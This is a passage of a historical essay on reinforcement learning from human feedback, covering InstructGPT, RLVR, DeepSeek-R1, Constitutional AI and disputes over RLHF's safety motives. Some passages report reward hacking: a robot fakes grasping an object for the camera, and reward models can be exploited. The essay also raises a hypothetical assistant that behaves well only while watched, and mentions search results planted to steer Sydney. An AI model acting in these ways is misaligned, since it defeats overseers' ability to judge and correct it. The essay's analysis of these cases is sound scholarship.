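Ouyang and colleagues applied the summarization method to prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into a test page for its models. About 57% of these prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. This time, the researchers paid labelers to write demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, including some the labelers had made up, and trained GPT-3 on those demonstrations. Labelers then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used PPO to train the models on a reward learned from these rankings.

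Ranking answers produces more comparisons than choosing a winner. Ranking K answers gives K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, so 4 answers give 6 pairs and 9 answers give 36. The pairs overlap heavily because each answer appears in K − 1 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model memorized its training data after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

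In the best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

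GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so it may continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. The comparison between the models with 1.3 and 175 billion parameters therefore reflects how unsuited the larger model was to the job more than the difference in size. It also doesn't isolate the effect of training on human comparisons, because demonstrations supplied part of the gain. Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a good prompt, then the model trained only on demonstrations, and the models trained on comparisons highest. The figures for fabrication have the same limitation, because GPT-3 had received neither kind of training.

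More reassuringly, labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on.

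RL also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. A stronger KL penalty did not fully fix this and greatly reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues got better results by mixing in text from GPT-3's original training during RL, although the models still trailed GPT-3 on some tests. The Atari work had not used anything similar.

### What stayed the same

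| Experiment | Task | Feedback | Starting model | Optimizer | Collection | Labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots, Atari | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | Random network | Policy gradients | Online | Contractors; researchers for two robot tasks and the new behaviors |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Atari | Demonstrations, then up to 6,800 comparisons per game | Network trained to imitate an expert | Deep Q-learning | Online | Mostly a simulated judge; some contractors |
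| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Writing style, summaries | 5,000 choices among four for style, 60,000 for summaries | GPT-2 | PPO with KL penalty | Both; online for the best summaries | Freelancers through Scale AI |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | About 65,000 comparisons | GPT-3-style model trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries | PPO with KL penalty | Large batches | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge |
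| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Instructions | Demonstrations, then rankings for about 33,000 prompts | GPT-3 trained on paid demonstrations | PPO with KL penalty and original training text | Mostly from models before RL | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale |

All five experiments combine human choices, a reward model and RL, but everything else in the table varies. The researchers usually changed several things at once, so comparing papers can't show how much each change contributed. Tests within the papers give a better idea.

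Pretraining probably mattered most. Teaching an agent one Atari game took about as many comparisons as teaching GPT-2 a style of writing, which suggests that the language model already had most of the necessary ability. The reward model benefited too, because Ziegler and colleagues built it from the same pretrained network, so it could process text from the start. Ibarz and colleagues had used part of a network trained on photographs in their Atari reward model, but it helped very little.

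The choice of RL algorithm mattered a great deal in Atari but less in summarization. Stiennon and colleagues tried a method without RL, in which a model writes many summaries and the reward model picks the best. When this method and RL reached the same average predicted reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality. Generating hundreds of summaries to pick one takes a lot of compute, so RL was still useful in practice, but the quality came mainly from the reward model.

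In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that feedback generally has to be intertwined with RL, a conclusion that later work partly reversed. In 2019, collecting feedback throughout training made no difference to style, though labelers preferred the summaries of the model trained this way in about 65% of comparisons. The two later projects drew most of their labels from models that had not yet undergone RL, and did better than any before them.

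The evidence supports "one method improving" only for the reward model, which researchers kept and enlarged, from two layers of 64 units for the 2017 robots to six billion parameters in 2022. The other parts of the later method were not in the 2017 procedure. Pretraining came from language modeling, the KL penalty came from work on music and dialogue, and learning from demonstrations came from a separate literature on imitation.

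### The people who did the judging

Histories organized by paper rarely mention the contractors who supplied most of the human judgments. In 2017 they signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and chose between clips with the arrow keys, taking three to five seconds per choice. For Atari, they were instructed to play the game for five minutes first. Christiano and colleagues thank four of them by name: Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards and Heather Tran. The researchers estimated the labeling cost at $36, but that figure does not show what any contractor was paid.

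In 2019, the researchers collected labels through Scale AI, which tested freelancers with questions mixed in among the real ones, removed those who did badly, and threw away their answers. The published label counts therefore understate how much work people did. On Reddit summaries, labelers picked the same best summary as a researcher only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random choice. Labelers agreed with one another 46% of the time, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers had not intended.

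One night that year, while the researchers were asleep, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested that any labeler should be able to halt training, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line. Their suggestion implies that labelers were reading this material and had no way to halt the training.

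Stiennon and colleagues worked with labelers directly. They paid them by the hour, and also for training, but do not report the rate. Labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post, then rated their preference on a nine-point scale. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room and during office hours, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 62% were women, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. The researchers thank 36 contractors by name.

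This supervision was meant to make labelers judge as the researchers would. Stiennon and colleagues define a good summary by their own judgment and say they hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. The supervision worked, since on one set of summaries labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. So the "human feedback" in the paper's title was largely other people applying the researchers' own standard.

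Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect a particular group. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, chosen partly for recognizing sensitive content and partly for agreeing with the researchers. Usually only one person labeled each comparison. The instructions also changed between training and evaluation. When producing training data, labelers were told to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request might be harmful, but in the final evaluations they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

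## Training recipes and the claim that reasoning opened a new era

InstructGPT's three stages (imitation, a reward model, then RL) were the standard recipe for about two years. Since late 2024, many writers have added a new period in which automatic checks replace human judgments as the source of reward. Published recipes show that training on automatic checks grew quickly, but also that developers kept training on preferences, which now come mostly from AI models rather than people.

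### Three versions of the change

Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) describes a stable recipe of pretraining, imitation and RLHF, to which laboratories added RLVR in 2025 as a major new stage. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the company's o1 model of late 2024 the first demonstration and its o3 model of early 2025 the obvious turning point. He describes imitation and RLHF as short stages and says RLVR can run much longer because its rewards are "objective (non-gameable)". He adds that the longer runs used computing power that laboratories had meant for pretraining. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025) similarly says that reasoning models trained with RLVR "essentially dominated" the year.

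Lambert divides post-training by method rather than by period. Instruction finetuning teaches a model to answer questions in the right format. Preference finetuning, which includes RLHF, teaches style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Reinforcement finetuning, in the form of RLVR, improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. The names are slightly misleading because RLHF also uses reinforcement learning, though its reward comes from a different source than RLVR's.

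The boldest version comes from David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook. Their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* divides AI into three eras: an era of simulation, when RL mastered games; an era of human data; and an era of experience, which is just beginning. They object that RLHF relies on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was good provides a "grounded" reward.

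Silver and Sutton's distinction counts some human feedback as grounded, alongside automatic checks, since the person eating the cake is giving human feedback. Cobot's users, who rewarded remarks they had just read in their chat room, and the people who compared gaits while walking in an exoskeleton also gave grounded feedback. Even the 2017 labelers saw what the robot had done. The objection applies mainly to language models, whose labelers judge advice that nobody has followed yet. Silver and Sutton also suggest letting users' satisfaction adjust a reward function built from signals such as heart rate or exam results, so human feedback would still guide training in their new era.

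### Tülu 3: a small last stage

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR and released the data and code for every stage of their recipe. They first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models to imitate answers to 939,344 prompts. AI models had written most of these answers, and the two datasets written by volunteers and expert workers supplied fewer than 2% of the prompts. The researchers then trained the models with DPO on 354,192 preference examples, also produced by AI models. Finally, they used RL on roughly 10,000 prompts, such as mathematics problems and instructions to write exactly three paragraphs. An answer earned a fixed reward if it passed an automatic check and nothing otherwise.

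| Model size (parameters) | Average score after imitation | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

Preference training added between 2.1 and 4.1 points, while RLVR added at most 1.1. Even on MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest model gained 10.5 points from DPO and only 1.7 from RLVR. The largest model instead lost 3.5 points on MATH with DPO and gained 7.4 with RLVR. The recipe that gave RLVR its name therefore gave little sign of a new era, except perhaps in its largest model.

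### DeepSeek-R1: automatic checks, then preferences

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the recipe most often cited as the start of the reasoning era. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. One of them, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL, with rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program checked mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and checked code by running tests.

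R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compared them with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many later developers therefore trained only on problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

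R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages to fix these problems.

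| Stage | Source of judgment | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL only | Automatic checks | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1: imitation of thousands of readable examples | Selection of the examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1: RL on reasoning | Automatic checks, including one for language | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1: imitation of about 800,000 examples | Selection of the model's best answers, plus general data | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
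| R1: RL on all tasks | Automatic checks, with reward models in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The language check rewarded the model based on the share of its words that were in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but Guo and colleagues kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. A reward can thus be fully automatic and still reflect a human preference.

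The last stage used two reward models. To train the one for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They trained the safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, labeled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. Human input was more direct in the imitation data, where Guo and colleagues say they used human annotation for tasks without a reliable reward.

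AlpacaEval and ArenaHard test how well a model answers general requests, and R1's scores on them rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points in the last stage of training. The earlier RL on reasoning had raised its AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points and lowered its ArenaHard score by 3.8, so the preference rewards probably explain much of the later gain. But an AI model judges both tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. The scores show that R1 learned to give answers that AI judges prefer, which is weaker evidence that people preferred them too.

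Guo and colleagues limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because the model could learn to exploit them if training continued. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, says the preference rewards came later because they were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. The two explanations are compatible, but only the first supports Karpathy's view that automatic checks allow much longer training.

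R1 is weaker evidence for the claim that RLVR took over pretraining's computing budget. Lambert puts its RL at 147,000 GPU-hours and the pretraining of its base model at 2.8 million, so RL was about 5% of the total. If RL used a much larger share in other 2025 models, those models came later or their developers have not published the figures.

### Judgments from AI models

A division between human feedback and automatic checks has no obvious place for AI feedback. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. People write a list of principles, such as not encouraging violence. A language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to these principles, then learns to imitate the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using one of the principles and chooses the better answer in each pair. Its choices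 train a reward model, and RL proceeds as in RLHF. In the original experiments, AI judgments replaced human ones only for harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

Constitutional AI keeps the mathematics of RLHF, including the reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula, but reduces the human contribution from thousands of separate choices to a short text. Historians who define the method by its use of comparisons will see hardly any break here, while those who define it by the involvement of people will see a larger break than the one RLVR made two years later. Under the minimum criterion used earlier, that an agent learns from people's judgments of its behavior, neither Tülu 3's preference stage nor R1's helpfulness rewards belong in the history. Human judgments reach these models mostly indirectly, through AI judges that developers had trained on human preferences.

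Lambert suggests as a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data are consistent but more biased. Studies have found, for example, that language models prefer their own answers to those of other models. The rule may understate human bias, since the 2019 labelers seemed to favor copied sentences. Some later researchers send the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to an AI model.

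Rubrics extend AI feedback to questions that have no single correct answer. Before training, an AI model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and during training an AI judge scores answers against that list. In one set of instructions for science questions, which Lambert reproduces, the model must write 7 to 20 criteria. Desirable features have weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes have weights of −1 or −2. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for an essential fact, 3 for a clear explanation and 1 for a helpful example, and subtracts 2 for a common mistake. If the points are added, an answer that has the fact and the explanation but lacks the example and makes the mistake earns 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 points out of 9.

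Rubrics became popular in late 2024 and 2025, as developers looked for ways to apply RLVR to more tasks. The training resembles RLVR, but a model still has to judge things like whether an explanation is clear, as in Constitutional AI. A history that counts rubrics as verifiable rewards will overstate how quickly human-style judgment disappeared.

### The recipes of 2026

The most fully documented recipes in use at the start of 2026 came from the last weeks of 2025. The Allen Institute for AI published data and intermediate models for every stage of Olmo 3 Think. Like Tülu 3's recipe, this one includes DPO on preferences from AI models. Its developers relied partly on a theory called Delta Learning, which holds that the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matters more than how good either one is. The recipe ends with RL, which for the updated 3.1 version took about four weeks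 on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours, close to the figure for R1.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano combines imitation with large-scale RL. According to Lambert, Nvidia's recipes of this kind use both AI feedback and human preference data from Scale AI, the company that supplied OpenAI's labelers in 2019. This is the clearest published case of people still comparing answers to train a reasoning model. K2-V2, released ten days earlier, learned to reason by imitation alone, with no RL in its post-training.

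| Recipe | Human comparisons | AI comparisons | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Not for helpfulness | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 Think, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K2-V2, 2025 | No | No | No |

Some recipes are harder to arrange in stages. Lambert writes that developers sometimes train several specialized models and then merge them into one, as Cohere did for Command A. One specialized model can learn mathematics from automatic checks while another learns conversation from preferences, so developers can use methods from supposedly different eras at the same time.

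### Succession, branch or return

R1 and three of the four other recipes in the table use both automatic checks and preferences, which suggests that automatic checks have not replaced human feedback. Karpathy himself describes them as an addition to the recipe. The idea of a new era better describes where attention and money have gone. Lambert writes that most innovation in post-training now concerns RLVR and reasoning.

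The dates overlap as well. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) used known answers to select which of a model's own explanations it should learn from in 2022, the same year as InstructGPT. TRICE did something related in 2023. These methods were smaller in scale, or improved mathematics at the expense of other abilities, so R1 can still count as a turning point in results. The idea came several years before the large demonstration, as it did with the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

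Benchmark scores may also exaggerate the change. Karpathy points out that benchmarks are almost always verifiable tasks, so laboratories can train on very similar problems. A method that works on verifiable tasks will look especially good on these benchmarks, while improvements in tone or judgment are harder to see.

The recipes fit the idea of a branch better than that of a new era. Developers use automatic checks where answers are checkable and preferences elsewhere, and both kinds of training use the same reinforcement learning methods. GRPO is a simplified form of PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. R1's training also kept the KL penalty, at the same strength Anthropic had used in 2022. Several later developers of reasoning models removed the penalty because their rewards were less open to exploitation.

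These shared methods complicate Silver and Sutton's history. They write that RLHF bypassed core RL ideas such as value functions, which predict future reward, and they present R1 as an early sign of a return to learning from experience. But in this respect R1 uses less of classical RL than InstructGPT did. PPO, which InstructGPT used, normally trains a second network to predict future reward, and R1's algorithm, GRPO, removes that network.

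The third reading treats RLVR as a return to older practice. RL on automatic scores came before human feedback in training neural language systems. In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and co-authors trained translation and summarization systems by RL on BLEU and ROUGE, and the scores rose. In 2017, Romain Paulus and co-authors trained a summarizer purely on ROUGE. Of their models, it had the highest ROUGE scores and wrote the least readable summaries. Stiennon and colleagues brought in human comparisons because such scores were poor proxies for quality.

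The 2017 Atari experiments made a similar exchange on purpose, training agents without the game's score to prepare for tasks that have no score. RLVR returns to training on a score when the task provides one.

The return to automatic scoring is only partial, because the new checks are better than the old ones. A sentence has many good translations, and BLEU penalizes those that differ from the reference. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so a program can compare a model's answer with it directly. Even so, "non-gameable" is too strong. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. With rubrics, developers are again using an automatic score as a proxy for quality, and that score may disagree with people's judgments, as BLEU and ROUGE scores did.

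The base models have changed too. R1-Zero's base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so RL had correct answers to reinforce from the start. Guo and colleagues also found that some pretraining web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained its chat models on human feedback, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from human judgments even though its own RL used none.

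### What the published recipes leave out

Companies with the strongest models publish the least about how they train them. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. Some developers released more in 2025. Lambert lists 26 reasoning-model reports from that year, of which 24 came with the model's weights and 10 with all or most of the training data. None of the 26 reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

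The details these companies do disclose suggest that they use a mixture of training methods. OpenAI trained o1, which Karpathy counts as the first RLVR model, to consult written safety policies as it reasoned, and Anthropic has continued to use Constitutional AI for Claude. Neither fact shows how much of the training used human comparisons, AI judgments or automatic checks.

The gap probably makes human feedback look rarer than it is. Lambert estimates that a serious set of human preferences costs between $100,000 and $1 million. Most open projects can't afford that, so the groups that publish full recipes have a strong reason to use AI judges. Large companies can afford it, and Lambert reports that the industry often regards human data as a major competitive advantage, which gives them a reason to keep it secret.

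## What the authors said about safety, and how lineage changes the reading

Developers who keep their training data secret have often written openly about why they train on human feedback. From 2017 to 2022, the OpenAI researchers who developed RLHF gave safety as one of their reasons in every major paper. A history that begins with their work makes safety look like the reason the method exists. If the history starts in 2001 or 2011 instead, later researchers appear to have taken up an existing idea, partly for safety.

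### Safety and usefulness in the papers

The early experiments dealt with practical problems of teaching. Isbell's group adapted a chat-room agent to its users' tastes, Pilarski's group worked on controllers for artificial arms, and Akrour's group was interested in robot swarms. Some of Knox and Stone's trainers could not program, and Joachims wanted better search results. In each case, people could tell good results from bad ones, and the researchers needed an easy way to get that knowledge into a machine.

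Christiano and colleagues kept this aim in 2017. They wanted a method that non-experts could use without spending much time on it. They first justify the work by arguing that deep RL had succeeded only where the reward was well specified, and that removing this limit would greatly extend its uses. They turn to safety in the next paragraph, where they link badly specified rewards to concerns about misalignment. They cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a magazine article by Stuart Russell on whether to fear "supersmart robots", and a 2016 paper on problems in AI safety whose authors include Christiano and Amodei. The abstract does not mention safety.

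In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning rewards for language was key to making RL "practical and safe", and their conclusion discusses the two goals separately. On practicality, they wrote that imitation alone does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes by itself, and that nobody can define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part in it. On safety, they looked ahead to three proposals for supervising AI on tasks too hard for an unaided person to judge. In amplification, people break a hard question into parts and get help from AI systems. In debate, two systems argue and a person decides who is right. In recursive reward modeling, systems trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next system. All three need people and machines to communicate, so Ziegler and colleagues saw human feedback on language as a first step.

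Stiennon and colleagues write that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated their methods "in part". Later they say that their main motivation is to align machine learning with its designers' preferences. The two statements are compatible because the researchers also use "aligning" for everyday problems, such as video recommendations that promote click-bait. An inaccurate summary is easy to notice and does little harm, but they expect more capable systems to make mistakes that are harder to spot and have worse consequences. They also warn that someone could use the same techniques to make a model more persuasive and manipulate people's beliefs.

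By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were presenting InstructGPT as part of a research program to align AI with human intentions, with the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020 as its earlier stages. They admit that working on current models does not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RL took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken. Because customers found the resulting model more helpful, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment was a better investment than larger models, at least for those customers' tasks.

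| Year | Safety reason | Practical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Agents' objectives may not match people's values | Deep RL could take on tasks without a written reward |
| 2019 | Debate and similar methods need feedback in language | Imitation and automatic scores are not enough for good text |
| 2020 | Capable systems' mistakes will be subtler and more serious | Standard training does not aim at good summaries |
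| 2022 | Techniques tested now may work on future systems | Models become more useful to customers at low cost |

In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but say those companies want good performance on their own product rather than progress in aligning general-purpose systems. By this standard, the same training run could be alignment research at one company and product development at another, depending on its purpose.

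### How "misaligned" changed its meaning

In the 2017 paper, misalignment means a gap between people's values and an RL system's objectives. The worry is that a capable agent will pursue the wrong objective effectively. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used the word in this sense and also for the gap between imitating human-written text and producing a good summary. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called the language-modeling objective misaligned because predicting the next word on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

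Next-word prediction is a way to get a model that can write, and nobody had proposed it as a statement of what people value. Calling it misaligned extended the word from agents with dangerous goals to models that don't do what a customer asked. For example, when Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story ideas. By the 2022 definition, this is a failure of alignment, though the model was only continuing a pattern.

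A model could also pass the 2022 test and still be dangerous in the 2017 sense. For example, an assistant might follow every instruction while people are checking its work, then pursue a different goal once they stop. Labelers would rate its answers highly, and the reward model would learn to do the same. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

Their results on toxic language show that even an ordinary model can get better at following instructions, including harmful ones, without becoming safer. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it was no better than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

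The broader meaning also raises the question of whose wishes count. Ouyang and colleagues list the labelers, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied prompts. OpenAI chose those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. A customer's interests may also conflict with those of its users, as when a company wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. Christiano and colleagues could write about "our values" in 2017 without facing this problem, because their contractors judged which robot had moved further to the right.

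The change of meaning may have been made in good faith. Ouyang and colleagues argue that working on deployed models shows which techniques succeed, and that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. But a history that uses "alignment" for both concerns can make a more obedient chatbot look like direct progress on the problem Bostrom described.

### Announcements and team names

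The 2017 announcements emphasized safety more than the paper did. OpenAI's began by calling the removal of hand-written goals a step towards safe AI, and ended by inviting readers to join its safety team. DeepMind's, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), introduced the work as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. Both warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behavior.

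The message reached the press and other researchers. The Register put safety in its headline, *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). In November, Jessica Yung repeated the warning about slightly wrong goals in her abstract for a Cambridge seminar on the paper, and suggested that the method for teaching physical movements might one day be used to teach moral values.

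The paper was for reviewers at a machine learning conference, who wanted to know what the method could do, while the announcements were for the public and for people who might want a job in AI safety. Each group got the reasons most likely to interest it. A historian who reads only the paper will probably underestimate the safety motive. The announcements alone don't show how much the researchers also wanted to make RL more widely useful.

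The announcements also discuss failures openly. In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick lines in the scene to help people judge depth. Leike and colleagues included the Pong agent that never tried to score, and called people's ability to correct such behavior a crucial part of any safety system. Later work on language models relied much less on correction during training.

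Team names give further but weaker evidence. OpenAI described the 2017 work as that of its safety team. The 2020 summarization paper came from the "Reflection team", whose name reveals little about its purpose. Filan (2021) introduced an interview with Christiano by saying that Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT a project of the Alignment team. The names show that OpenAI placed most of this work with people employed to study safety, but not why the company paid for it or later put the results into a product.

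### What Christiano said in 2023

Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. By then many people concerned about AI risk thought the work had done harm, so he had an interest in defending it. Still, much of his account agrees with what he and his colleagues wrote at the time.

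Christiano believed in 2015, and still believed in 2023, that the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people rate an AI system's actions by their expected consequences and train the system to take actions they would rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble and possibly fail completely, because people may be unable to foresee an action's consequences, and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He hoped that methods such as amplification could help.

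According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 were not interested in these difficulties because they thought human judgments were too expensive to train on. He worked on RLHF to remove that objection, so that people would start on the harder problems. This explains why so much of the 2017 paper is about labeling costs. It also fits the 2019 paper, in which Ziegler and colleagues named amplification and debate as the eventual goals.

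The work on RLHF used feedback from real people partly for presentation. Christiano had considered using only simulated feedback, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing.

Christiano's account also changes how the first two of Lambert's three eras fit together. By mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford had built a prototype with language models, using an older kind of neural network, but the results were not good enough to pursue. Christiano then planned a full version for the first half of 2018. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, thought language was the most important area to study and started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. The researchers had wanted to work on language from the start, so the boundary between robots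 and language marks when the technology was ready.

The move into products was a bigger change. After the summarization results, some members of the team began applying the method in production. That effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano's reasons for starting the research therefore can't explain why OpenAI deployed it, especially since he left the company at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT.

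### Did the research speed up commercial AI?

The strongest objection to Christiano's account is that RLHF made language models easier to sell and so brought more money into AI before anyone knew how to control very capable systems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this case in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at roughly $10 billion of additional investment in AI. He thought that without RLHF, developers would have found it much harder to stop chatbots from saying controversial things, the biggest problem with earlier ones.

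Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and released it in a way that let many more people try it, and people had not appreciated how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He accepted the $10 billion figure after Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total. They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI 1 to 4 weeks closer, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days.

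All of these numbers are guesses, but there is some evidence on whether imitation would have been enough. Labelers in the InstructGPT experiments preferred the model trained on comparisons to one trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. That is a sizable difference, but it doesn't show how many fewer people would have used a chatbot trained on demonstrations alone.

Other evidence in the dispute depends on what counts as RLHF. Christiano compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and considered the improvement modest. The second used RL with a reward model. The first had apparently learned to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so it also depended on human judgments of model behavior. As one commenter pointed out, some people would call both methods RLHF. If the term covers both, the comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened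 without RLHF. OpenAI may also have used different underlying data for the two models.

The failures of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in early 2023 can't show how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, because the two chatbots differed in too many other ways. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and described the result as economically unviable. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, and blamed poor training. Sydney could also read search results, which users deliberately filled with material to influence it.

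A second objection is that if companies would soon have developed RLHF for profit anyway, safety researchers achieved little by doing it first, and if not, those researchers are responsible for more of the commercial boom. Christiano answered that timing matters in both cases. He thought an earlier start had let researchers move on to harder problems sooner, and that any harm had to be weighed against this benefit. But an early start also gives companies longer to profit from the method, so the argument depends on how much safety research the extra time produced.

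Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He conceded that researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to smaller models, and he called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

Critics also worried that RLHF would hide problems by training models to avoid behavior that looks bad, which could leave behavior that looks fine but is harmful. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, and that if developers didn't use it, they would hide the same symptoms with cruder fixes. He also thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of systems misleading their overseers. But he rejected the idea that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment,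 and said each project needs its own argument for why it addresses an important failure.

### Later critics, flattery and the 2026 warning

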